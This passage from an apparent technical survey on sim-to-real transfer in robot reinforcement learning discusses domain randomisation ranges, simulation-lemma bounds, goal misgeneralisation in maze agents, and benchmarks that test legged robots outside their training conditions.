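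Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in small mazes. The maze layout and the object's position varied, but in the first experiments the object was always a yellow line. They then gave 100 of these agents a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Most still moved through the maze competently, but many went to the line and others to the gem. Computer images encode yellow as red plus green, and some agents had probably learned to detect the line by its green component and others by its red one. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which also determined the mazes each agent saw.

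The closest match to a literal $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ is in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025). They trained several networks to imitate the same expert, then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to confirm that the networks behaved identically in the training environment. When they changed the environment, combining the networks gave more robust behavior than using a single one. The networks therefore no longer all agreed, since combining them would have made no difference if they had.

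### Two worlds that call for opposite actions

A designer can't tell from simulator data which of the two policies is better. Suppose the quadruped's sensors detect the same wobble in two possible real worlds. In one, the leg has cracked, and the robot must ease off or the leg will snap. In the other, the leg is sound but the floor is a foam mat, and the robot must push harder or it will trip. The simulator contains neither effect, so the training data are equally consistent with both worlds.

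Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong action 0, and the policy pushes harder with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $1-p$ with the cracked leg and $p$ on the mat. These add up to 1, so the expected reward is at most 1/2 in at least one of the two worlds. This holds for every policy, regardless of its network or training time. Memory helps only if the robot survives its first mistake, and training at $z=0$ doesn't reward learning to try one action and then switch. An alarm can detect the wobble if it is reliable, but it doesn't reveal which action is right.

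In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a similar result for classifiers. Their learner gets labeled examples from a source and unlabeled examples from a target. In their simplest example, the inputs are points on a line, with source points at odd multiples of a small spacing and target points at even multiples. One rule labels every target point 1, another labels every target point 0, and both agree on all the source points. Any classifier's target error rates under the two rules add to 1, so under at least one of them it gets at least half of the target points wrong.

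However closely the training inputs are spaced, a new input between two of them comes without a guarantee unless we assume that nearby inputs have similar answers. For a known class of classifiers, Ben-David and colleagues identify two conditions that together are enough for a guarantee. The source and target inputs must be similar, by a measure that depends on the class, and one classifier in the class must do well on both. If either condition fails, the guarantee disappears, even if source and target share the same labeling rule. For a robot, the second condition would roughly mean that some policy works well both in simulation and in reality, which nobody can confirm from simulation alone.

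Even under stronger assumptions, the learner can need an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a case where source and target are closely related and some classifier in a small, known class makes no mistakes on the target. The number of examples required still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

Even when the equations are exactly right, several sets of parameter values may fit the data equally well, as with the quadruped's heavy body and weak motors, and these can lead to very different outcomes. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a simulated epidemic. Infections at first grow at a rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so they can't distinguish $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ from $\beta=1.2$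 with $D=1$, since both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Yet under the standard equations, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 percent in the second.

### Possible failures and likely ones

Both constructions rule out a guarantee by showing that failure is possible, but they don't show how often a policy will fail when $z$ changes. The same reasoning rules out a guarantee that a stone dropped tomorrow will fall, because every observation so far is consistent with gravity stopping at midnight.

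In practice, however, $z$ is not chosen to defeat the policy. Most physical effects increase gradually, and a leg that flexes by a tenth of a millimeter moves much like a rigid one. Learned policies also tend to be simpler than $\pi_B$, which needs a special rule for wobbles even though training never rewarded such a rule. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs will behave much the same with a slight wobble as with no wobble.

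Good evidence supports this reply. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and the policy of Peng and colleagues kept pushing its puck even with a packet of chips stuck to the underside. The maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek support it only partly. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents could still navigate and strongly preferred the gem. What the agents had in common carried over reliably, so a shared preference for simple solutions makes behavior more predictable, but that behavior would still have been wrong for a designer who wanted the agents to find lines.

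Smoothness gives only limited protection against shifts outside the training variation. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simple kind of neural network mathematically and found that, for any one trained network, some small shift of the inputs can roughly triple its error while hardly affecting an independently trained network with the same error on unshifted inputs. But finding that shift requires knowing the network's random weights, and a natural disturbance would match it only by accident.

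A policy that succeeds in most of the worlds consistent with training may still do badly on average. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, assign probabilities to these worlds and ask which policy has the best average result. In one of their examples, an action gives a reward of 1 per step in most worlds but $-c$ per step in a fraction $\epsilon$ of them, while waiting gives 0. If $\epsilon=0.01$ and $c=200$, always acting is the best policy in 99 percent of worlds, but its average reward is $0.99-2=-1.01$ per step. Choosing between acting and waiting with equal probability halves that loss, and always waiting avoids it. A robot that could injure somebody in a rare situation faces a similar choice.

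They also show how ordinary training can leave a policy unprepared for its own mistakes. An agent had to label a picture of clothing and lost a point for each wrong guess until it got the label right. After training on 10,000 pictures, it kept repeating the same wrong guess when it mislabeled a new one. Another version of the agent eliminated labels it had already tried, and a third guessed at random after the first miss. Both matched the original in training and did better on new pictures. First guesses on the training pictures were right, so training had not rewarded a sensible second guess. The new pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, which is an easier situation than an unmodeled factor.

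Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on only 50 levels of a maze game. Its performance on new levels fell as training went on, and it ended up worse than the random policy it started from. Their own method, which trains several linked policies on different samples of the levels and combines them, avoided this decline. With 200 training levels, it beat the standard algorithm on three of four games.

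### How similar is similar enough?

A classical result called the simulation lemma turns the argument from smoothness into a number. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulated and real probabilities of the next state differ by at most $e$ in total variation. Rewards are the same in both worlds and lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

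where $V$ is the expected discounted reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) includes a proof of this version. One step of mismatch sends at most a fraction $e$ of the probability to the wrong next states. The values of two states differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the step costs at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. The mismatch can recur at every later step, which brings in another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is a relative of the misfit penalty that Fickinger and colleagues derived, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the horizon.

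At $\gamma=0.99$ the right side is $9{,}900\,e$, while no policy's return can exceed 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once $e$ exceeds about 0.0101, which means the simulator misplaces just over 1 percent of the probability at each step.

Part of this is an artifact of the proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the classical argument lets the two worlds drift apart by another $e$ at every step, even after the total has passed 100 percent. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. At least a fraction $(1-e)^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps, which leads to

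$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

| Mismatch per step, $e$ | Classical bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0101 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83 |

(All values are for $\gamma=0.99$, where the maximum possible reward is 100.)

The new bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In a quadruped version of their example, a walking robot earns 1 per step and a fallen robot earns 0 forever. The simulated robot never falls, while the real one falls with probability $e$ at each step. If $e$ is 0.0101, the simulated robot earns 100 and the real one 50. At 50 steps per second, the real robot lasts about two seconds on average.

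The designer also wants to know how much better some other policy would have done on the real robot. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the best policy on the real robot by at most twice the difference in value, since the simulator may overestimate the value of the first and underestimate the value of the second. Twice 50 is 100, so this guarantee becomes empty at the same $e$ of about 0.0101, even with the sharper analysis. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* concludes that progress has to come from a better objective for training the simulator, since more careful analysis would gain little.

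The lemma supports the roboticist's reply only when the mismatch $e$ is very small. Because $e$ is the worst case over all states and actions, a weak battery that affects only jumps could put it close to 1 even for a robot that never jumps.

A designer also cannot calculate $e$ for a factor that nobody has thought of. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a useful assumption should be one an expert in the field can judge. But few roboticists could say whether their simulator is within 1 percent of reality in total variation at every state and action.

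### A guarantee against a stated set of disturbances

It is possible to prove robustness to worlds that training never included, provided the theorem states which worlds it covers. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, did this for a common training method that rewards a policy for acting unpredictably as well as for doing the task. Its objective is

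$$J_{\text{ME}}(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t\mid s_t]\right]$$

where $p$ is the training dynamics and $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, which is high when many actions are likely. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth, and the theorem uses $\alpha=1$.

An imaginary opponent may replace $p$ with any other dynamics $\tilde p$ in a set $\tilde{\mathcal P}$, which contains those that satisfy

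$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'\right]\le\epsilon$$

The left side becomes large when $\tilde p$ makes a formerly common transition rare. The opponent can spend the budget $\epsilon$ on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy has a larger budget. The theorem then gives

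$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}}J_{\text{ME}}(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;T\exp\big(J_{\text{ME}}(\pi;p,\bar r)\big)$$

where $\bar r=\tfrac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$ is a pessimistic version of the reward and $r$ must be positive. The right side involves only the training dynamics, so the designer can evaluate it without data from the disturbed world. In a simple example with linear motion and Gaussian noise, the opponent may widen the noise and shift the next state by $\beta$, as long as $\tfrac12\beta^2$ plus a constant fits within the budget per step.

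For the guarantee to hold, the designer has to train on $\bar r$, because the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Calculating $\bar r$ requires some knowledge of the dynamics, unless the noise is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine caution that their set differs from those used in standard robust control, and that the method may not protect against the disturbances in those sets. Their set can also exclude the undisturbed dynamics. If $\tilde p$ equals $p$, the ratio in the distance measure is 1 everywhere and the logarithm reflects only the size of the state and action spaces, which can exceed the budget.

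In simulation, maximum-entropy training coped with more than mild noise. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies to push a puck across an empty table and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst position of the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither succeeded at larger distances.

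The theorem doesn't cover the obstacle result. A solid obstacle makes some formerly possible movements impossible, so $\tilde p$ is zero where $p$ is not, and the opponent would need an infinite budget to add one. The policy's success there is still evidence that varied behavior can help with a new factor.

Random behavior can also hurt performance. Ghosh and colleagues describe a maze with a series of left-or-right turns, where the goal is at the end of either the all-left path or the all-right path. The best memoryless policy picks the first turn at random and then keeps going the same way, which reaches the goal half the time. If there are ten turns and the policy makes a wrong turn with probability 0.1 at each of the last nine, it reaches the goal on only 19 percent of attempts.

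## Simulation tests inside and beyond the trained ranges

A simulator makes it easy to test how a policy behaves just outside its randomization ranges, which no theorem predicts. Researchers train the policy on one range of values and then test it on values withheld from training, some inside the range and some beyond it. For the quadruped trained with masses from 9.6 to 14.4 kilograms, 13.07 kilograms is a withheld value inside the range, and 16 kilograms is one beyond it.

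This held-out design suits simulation because the tester can change one parameter and hold everything else fixed. Bolting 2 kilograms onto a real robot also shifts its center of mass, and by the hundredth trial the battery has drained and the feet have worn. A simulator starts every trial from the same condition. But the tester can vary only factors that someone has programmed into the simulator, which include mass but not a cracked leg.

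Such tests were once unusual. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers mostly judged algorithms by their performance in training. They found that this leads researchers to choose the wrong algorithm when the aim is to generalize.

### An early benchmark

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark of six small control tasks, each in three versions. The Deterministic version keeps every parameter at its default. The Random version draws each parameter from an interval around the default, and the Extreme version draws it from two bands, one on each side of that interval. For a one-legged hopping robot, motor power runs from 0.60 to 0.90 in Random worlds, and from 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 in Extreme ones. Torso density and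 friction follow the same rule, so every Extreme world has all its parameters outside the Random range.

The table gives success rates in percent for PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a memoryless network.

| Task | Trained and tested in the fixed world | Trained and tested in Random worlds | "Extrapolation" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| One-legged hopper | 86 | 40 | 10 |
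| Car on a hill | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Average of all six tasks | 78 | 71 | 48 |

The last column is easy to misread because it is the geometric mean of three success rates, and only one of them comes from agents trained in Random worlds and tested in Extreme ones. The other two come from agents trained in the fixed world, without any randomization. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that an agent from the fixed world would struggle in Random worlds and fail in Extreme ones, which means the size of the drop partly reflects their choice.

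Worlds outside the trained ranges can be easier than those inside. The car scored higher on extrapolation than in Random worlds, apparently because many Extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push, which gets it up the hill in a few steps.

Packer and colleagues also tested methods designed for generalization, and most did no better than ordinary training on varied environments. Focusing training on the tenth of sampled environments where the agent performed worst raised PPO's average extrapolation score from 48 to 59 percent, but the same technique almost never worked with another standard algorithm.

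### What counts as inside the range

These tasks vary only two or three parameters. With more, it becomes unclear what "interpolation" means. Suppose a simulator has 20 independent parameters, each uniform over its range. The chance that all of them fall in the middle 80 percent of their ranges is

$$0.8^{20}\approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percent. Nearly every training world is therefore extreme in something, and the average world is extreme in four parameters. Particular combinations of extremes remain rare, however: five given parameters all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in only one world out of 100,000.

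In most robotics papers, extrapolation means that at least one parameter lies outside its training range. A stricter definition uses the convex hull of the training draws, which is the set of all their weighted averages. A world outside the hull counts as extrapolation even if each of its values is in range. With a thousand draws, the hull covers nearly all possible combinations of values when there are two parameters, but almost none when there are many.

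If the $d$ parameters are independent and uniform, a new world drawn from the training ranges lies about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations from the center of the box. For the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized, that is nearly 10 standard deviations, and even a million training worlds would probably include none that far out in the same direction. Every point in the convex hull is a weighted average of training worlds and can't lie farther out than all of them, so the new world is outside the hull. If extrapolation means testing outside the hull, almost every test inside the ranges is extrapolation. Policies often pass such tests anyway, probably because only a few of the parameters matter much at a time.

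Policies can sometimes handle even a combination that was very rare in training. In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped to cross narrow beams with up to eight one-kilogram sandbags, stacked at random in a basket with room for three columns across. Their main tests put all the bags on the left. If each bag lands in a random column during training, only about one in 6,600 eight-bag episodes has all the bags on the left. The robot still crossed an 8-centimeter beam with this load in 95.3 percent of simulated trials. Training was long enough to include some lopsided loads, and the policy had presumably also learned from milder ones.

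A simulated world can be unfamiliar to a policy because of a combination of parameters that the designer never listed. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) trained policies to drive a car in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 with its engine power and mass between 75 and 125 percent of their defaults. They tested a grid of 441 settings between 50 and 150 percent, 320 of which had at least one value outside the training range. All five kinds of policy completed a lap in at least 98 percent of the out-of-range settings. The strongest of the older methods had trouble mainly with light cars that had powerful engines. A car with 150 percent of both power and mass is out of range in both values but has the default power-to-weight ratio. With 150 percent of the power and 50 percent of the mass, the ratio is three times the default, while in training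 it never exceeded 1.67 times the default.

Shape and weight interact in a similar way in *SOMA* (2026), which trained a quadruped to move boxes of 6 to 10 kilograms. With 12-kilogram boxes, the robot succeeded 90.3 percent of the time for medium shapes and 82 percent for tall, narrow ones that tip easily.

### Extensions of 10 or 20 percent

Several recent tests go only slightly past the training limits. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations*, Castillo, Lodha and Hereid (2025) trained the two-legged robot Digit to walk over simulated hills, slopes, stairs and uneven blocks, using a compressed map of the ground ahead. They report then raising the upper limits of the terrain parameters by 20 percent, but the maximum stair height they list rises only 10 percent, from 25 to 27.5 centimeters. The rate of walking for 9 seconds without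 a fall stayed high on hills and blocks and dropped slightly on slopes and stairs.

The extended test may have included few stairs taller than those in training. In training, step height follows a bell curve with a mean of 15 centimeters and a standard deviation of 10, cut off at the limits of the range. If the extended test kept the curve and moved only the cutoffs, about 7 percent of its stairs were taller than any in training, so a policy that failed on all of them would lose only about 7 percentage points in success rate.

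A humanoid test has the same difficulty, because its widened ranges still include the ones used in training. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 2,048 simulated copies of a 100-kilogram robot walk forward for 20 seconds. The domain-randomized policy succeeded in 94.1 percent of runs with its training ranges and 89.5 percent with ranges expanded by 10 percent, so failures rose from 120 to 216. Training varied the robot's link masses from 0.6 to 1.4 times their defaults and the test varied them from 0.56 to 1.44, so 91 percent of uniform test draws fall within the training range. Six quantities have ranges widened in about this proportion. If the draws are independent, 56 percent of the test worlds have all six quantities within their training ranges.

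The tests were meant to vary friction well beyond the training range, but the paper gives two conflicting test ranges. The range in the main text is 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal, which falls inside the 0.6 to 1.4 listed for training, while the range in an appendix is 0.4 to 1.85. According to the appendix, the tests also varied joint controller gains by up to 55 percent, which is not in the list of training settings. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from the 10 percent extension.

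Cha and colleagues compared this policy with one trained without varied masses or friction. During the second policy's training, small neural networks turned the robot's state into extra joint torques, with new random weights in each episode. Delay was the only ordinary parameter they randomized. The second policy succeeded in 99.7 percent of runs in the original ranges and 98.4 percent in the wider ones. This is good evidence that a policy can become robust to changes in a parameter that was not varied in training, if the training disturbances have similar effects. However, its failures rose from 6 to 33, proportionally more than the domain-randomized policy's. The comparison also doesn't show how much results vary across retrained policies, which D'Amour and colleagues found can differ most under unfamiliar conditions.

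A test slightly beyond the trained range can be uninformative if its success tolerance is as large as the extension. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a jumping robot at target heights from 0.5 to 1.2 meters, which extended 0.1 meters beyond the trained range at each end. A jump counted as a success if it came within 0.1 meters of the target, so a robot that always jumped to the nearest trained height would pass every test. The tested robot succeeded on every jump up to 1.1 meters and on 91 percent of jumps overall. If the 200 targets were evenly spaced, only about 37 percent of jumps above 1.1 meters succeeded.

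For the quadruped in the running example, lowering the friction limit by 10 percent reduces it from 0.4 to 0.36. That is still far above the 0.1 of an oily floor, and changing the friction doesn't simulate a cracked leg.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Success near the limit of the training range also gives little indication of where a policy will fail. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of policy for a quadruped with a 5.6-kilogram trunk, adding at most 3 kilograms during training. They tested the policies with up to three times the trunk's mass, on flat ground and on four kinds of terrain not used in training, with 1,024 runs for each combination of load and terrain. The table gives the average success rates in percent at the two heaviest loads.

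| Policy | 2.5 times the trunk's mass | 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network without memory | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Memory plus adaptive control, which adds correcting torques | 44.9 | 0.2 |
| Memory of the last 25 steps | 84.6 | 36.4 |
| Residual observer | 87.4 | 64.5 |

The residual observer is a simple model of the legs. It calculates how far the robot's motion departs from what the commanded torques should produce and passes the difference to the policy. If testing had stopped at 2.5 times the mass, this policy and the memory policy would have seemed about equally good, but with another 2.8 kilograms their results differed by 28 percentage points.

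Abrupt drops are unsurprising when the score records only whether the robot falls. As the load grows, a walking robot can steadily lose margin for correcting a stumble and still finish every trial until no margin is left. Continuous measures, such as speed error, can give earlier warning. When Yang and colleagues doubled the trunk's mass mid-walk, the plain network's average speed error rose from about 0.075 to 0.125 meters per second, while the residual-observer policy's rose only from about 0.08 to 0.09.

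It also helps to plot success across a wide span of values and mark the training limits, as *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) does for friction, mass and pushes. If the plot shows a sharp drop in success, a designer can try to move the drop by widening the training range, though a legged robot that Dai and colleagues trained on wide ranges ended up walking on its knees.

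### Limits of the motors and limits of the policy

A robot that collapses under a heavy load may have reached the limit of its motors, in which case better training would not help. Comparing its policy with the best one available for that load can test this. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the residual-observer policy succeeded in 64.5 percent of runs at triple mass. At least that share of runs was therefore physically possible, so motor limits alone cannot explain the memory policy's success rate of 36.4 percent.

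Without such a comparison, the two explanations are hard to separate. The box-carrying robot in *HLO-AMP* (2026) reaches the edge of its training range and the limit of its motors at about the same load, 7 to 8 kilograms. In *TACT-ful* (2026), two humanoid policies succeeded in 50 and 38 percent of simulated trials with 15 kilograms at the pelvis, and in about 37 and 35 percent with 20 kilograms. *TACT-ful* presents this narrowing gap as a sign that the load is nearing the boundary of the training distribution, but a shortage of motor torque could produce the same pattern.

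Training a specialist at exactly the test load would help settle such cases. Packer and colleagues trained agents in Extreme worlds. Those agents could serve as this kind of baseline, but the paper's extrapolation score does not include them.

### When the policy has to infer an unfamiliar value

Beyond the trained range, a policy with memory can fail because it estimates the new conditions wrongly or because it responds badly to correct estimates. The sandbag experiment helps distinguish these causes because part of the policy estimates the torso's mass, balance and inertia from recent movements. On the 8-centimeter beam, the success rate fell from 95.3 percent with 8 kilograms, the training limit, to 69.8 percent with 10. The mass estimates also became less accurate above 8 kilograms, which suggests that bad estimates caused the failures.

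But when Ren and colleagues trained a policy that received the true values instead of estimates, its success also declined with loads of 10 to 12 kilograms. The policy had never learned to walk with that much weight. Weak motors may explain part of the decline, since the manufacturer rates versions of the robot for at most 10 to 12 kilograms.

The racing experiments suggest that giving a policy the true values can even do harm. In a second test, Grooten and colleagues sorted about 500 car models by how unusual they were, trained policies on the most ordinary 80 percent and tested them on the rest. One policy received only the current state of the race, while another also received the car's true specifications.

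| Track | Unseen cars that completed a lap, without specifications (%) | With specifications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95 | 91 |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100 | 85 |
| Nürburgring | 82 | 90 |

On the ordinary cars, the specifications either improved the completion rate or left it at 100 percent. A possible explanation for the losses on two tracks is that a network that learns to rely on a specification may respond unpredictably to values unlike those in its training. The size of the effect is uncertain because each policy had only three training runs, and the Nürburgring result was in the opposite direction.

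Grooten and colleagues also tested a change they had not designed. The game's developers updated its physics, and the researchers ran the old policies in the new version without retraining or knowing exactly what had changed. The policy given the cars' true specifications failed to finish a lap with around 10 percent of the unseen cars. Their own method, which infers the car's behavior from the last 50 steps, failed with fewer than 5 percent. The specifications contained no information about the update, whereas the last 50 steps reflected both the car and the new physics.

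## What overly wide ranges cost

Widening a range to prevent failures just beyond it can make a robot slower or clumsier in ordinary conditions. Some of that loss would remain even with perfect training, because the best single policy for a varied set of worlds may not be the best for any one of them.

### A gait that is best on neither floor

Suppose the quadruped can trot, skate or crouch. Trotting is fast but ends in a fall on a slippery floor. Skating, which means pushing sideways and gliding, works well there but makes the robot stumble on a high-friction floor. Crouching with short steps is slow but works everywhere. The table gives the total reward per episode.

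| Gait | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Skate | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Crouch | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A policy that can't tell the floors apart has to treat both alike. The crouch then scores highest on the training objective, even though it scores 30 less than trotting on grippy floors and 20 less than skating on slippery ones. Choosing a gait at random doesn't help, because the average score of a mixture can't exceed that of the best gait in it.

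Let $q$ be the share of grippy floors in training. Trotting averages $100q$, skating $90-70q$ and crouching 70, so crouching scores highest when $q$ is between about 0.29 and 0.70. With friction from 0.4 to 1.1, where every floor grips, training produces the trot. If the designer extends the range down to 0.05, a third of the draws fall below 0.4. If all of those floors are slippery, the trot's average drops to 67 and training produces the crouch instead. A robot that walks only on carpet then scores 70 instead of 100 and gets no benefit from the wider range.

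In practice, Lee writes, a policy trained across very different dynamics may favor actions that are safe across the whole range, even on a robot with ordinary parameters. *Physical AI* warns that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in deployment. For example, a crouch that suits slippery floors might not help a robot with a cracked leg.

A policy with memory can recover most of the loss, as with the machine whose wires might be swapped. If it crouches for the first tenth of the episode and then switches to the best gait for its floor, it averages 92.5. But it has to infer the friction while crouching, which may not be possible if the gait is so careful that the feet never slip.

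### Harder learning is a separate cost

In the example, more training can't help a policy without memory, because the crouch is already the best it can do. Wide ranges can also prevent training from finding the best policy. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two effects separately, as a harder learning problem and potentially more conservative policies.

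Learning gets harder partly because the same number of episodes must cover more worlds, some of which may be unsolvable. A small network may also lack the capacity to represent several different gaits. Longer training should help with the first problem and a larger network with the second, but neither removes the compromise between worlds. Giving the policy the true parameters as input does remove it, but leaves the other difficulties.

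*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) ran a simulated one-legged hopper with a general policy, trained uniformly over a wide grid of settings, and with specialists, each trained at a single setting. The general policy did worse even though it was given the true parameters, so ignorance of the parameters can't explain the gap. The specialists together used about 4 billion simulated steps, over 300 times as many as the 12 million used for the paper's own method. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the general policy had too little training or too small a network.

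*Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) isolates the learning problem because its networks only had to imitate an existing voltage-converter controller. The study trained them with 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent of the full randomization range, and 30 to 50 percent gave the best balance. At 80 to 100 percent, the response to sudden changes could get worse, which the paper attributes to a harder approximation task. Average efficiency hardly changed at any width. Every network trained for 40 epochs, so longer training might have reduced the difference.

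*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 18 simulated control tasks and three training algorithms. The researchers trained policies without randomization and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges, called Narrow, Moderate, Broad and Extensive. In their harder test, body mass was 15 to 30 percent above or below its default, and four other quantities differed from their defaults by comparable amounts. The Broad and Extensive ranges included all of these test worlds, and the Narrow ranges included none. Yet wider ranges did not consistently give better results, and Narrow training did especially well on one task that involves spinning an object with a finger.

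Training on the wider ranges probably included few worlds like the test ones. If the five quantities vary independently, all of them fall in the test bands in about 3 percent of Broad worlds and 0.2 percent of Extensive ones. Hamed and colleagues also point to harder learning and less experience with each kind of world, but their design doesn't separate these effects from the policy compromising between different worlds. They also report only the best of several training runs in each condition, so readers can't tell how often training on wide ranges went badly.

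### A biped that walked on its knees

Dai and colleagues tested a TRON 1, a two-legged robot with small point feet that weighs about 19 kilograms. In one test it carried 15 kilograms on its torso, and in another the floor had a friction coefficient of 0.25.

Both test conditions fell outside the narrow training ranges (−1 to 3 kilograms for payload and 0.4 to 1.2 for friction) but inside the wide ones (−1 to 20 kilograms and 0.05 to 1.5). A history-based policy, also trained on the wide ranges, estimated the conditions from recent movements. Dai and colleagues trained another policy in a simulator that used values for the added mass and friction they had estimated from recorded motion.

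Their own method starts from both a policy trained on the narrow ranges and a neural network that predicts how the robot will move. They collected about 30 minutes of data in the target condition, using 20 policies to cover varied movements. They then corrected the prediction network with these data and continued training the policy inside it.

The simulated test ran for 1,000 seconds in a different simulator from the one used for the initial training, and the robot received a new walking command every 10 seconds. Success is the percentage of the 100 commands that the robot completed without failure, averaged over three training runs. Error is the difference between commanded and actual velocity, in meters per second.

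| Policy | Success with payload | Error with payload | Success on slippery floor | Error on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3.33 | 1.29 | 53.67 | 0.52 |
| Wide ranges | 0 | not given | 0 | not given |
| Wide ranges, history-based | 70.00 | 0.44 | 94.67 | 0.28 |
| Identified parameters | 96.00 | 0.32 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Adapted with target data | 97.33 | 0.24 | 98.67 | 0.27 |

Dai and colleagues gave the wide policy zeros because they required upright walking, and the robot walked on its knees in a deep crouch. This posture kept it stable across the wide range, so the zeros do not mean that it kept falling over. Dai and colleagues left out the policy's other scores, so readers cannot tell from the results how well it followed commands.

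The reward helps explain this gait. Following the commanded velocity earned up to 1.5 per step, while the penalty was only 0.04 for a torso 20 centimeters below the target height and 0.25 for each knee on the ground. Training on the narrow ranges with the same rewards did not produce a knee-walker, so the width mattered. A heavier penalty might still have kept the policy trained on the wide ranges upright, but the experiment didn't test this.

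Dai and colleagues write that the narrow policy lacked the torque to hold the payload, but the adapted policy carried it on the same robot with slightly less torque on average, so the motors were strong enough.

The history-based policy did far better than the plain wide one, as the gait example would suggest, but its success with the payload varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Dai and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the conservatism that wide ranges cause. But the adapted policy had half an hour of data from the exact test condition, and a specialized policy would probably beat a general one even if wide training had no other drawback.

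Identifying the parameters worked almost as well as adaptation for the payload, a simple change to a quantity already in the simulator. On the slippery floor, the procedure estimated friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the resulting policy failed on every command, possibly because the procedure can infer from a foot that doesn't slide only that friction is high enough to hold it. The policy trained on the narrow range had never trained at 0.25 either, but it completed about half the commands. A range can protect against a bad estimate even when it excludes the true value. This result is a reason for caution about Lee's otherwise sensible advice to identify the important dynamics first and then randomize around the remaining uncertainty.

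Dai and colleagues compared only the narrow and adapted policies on the real robot, with five trials per condition. The narrow policy failed every trial, while the adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the payload and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. These results support adaptation, although a policy with a true success rate of only 55 percent would succeed in all five trials about one time in 20. They provide no evidence about how training on wide ranges affects performance on hardware, because neither policy was trained that way.

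### Moderate ranges and unnecessary ones

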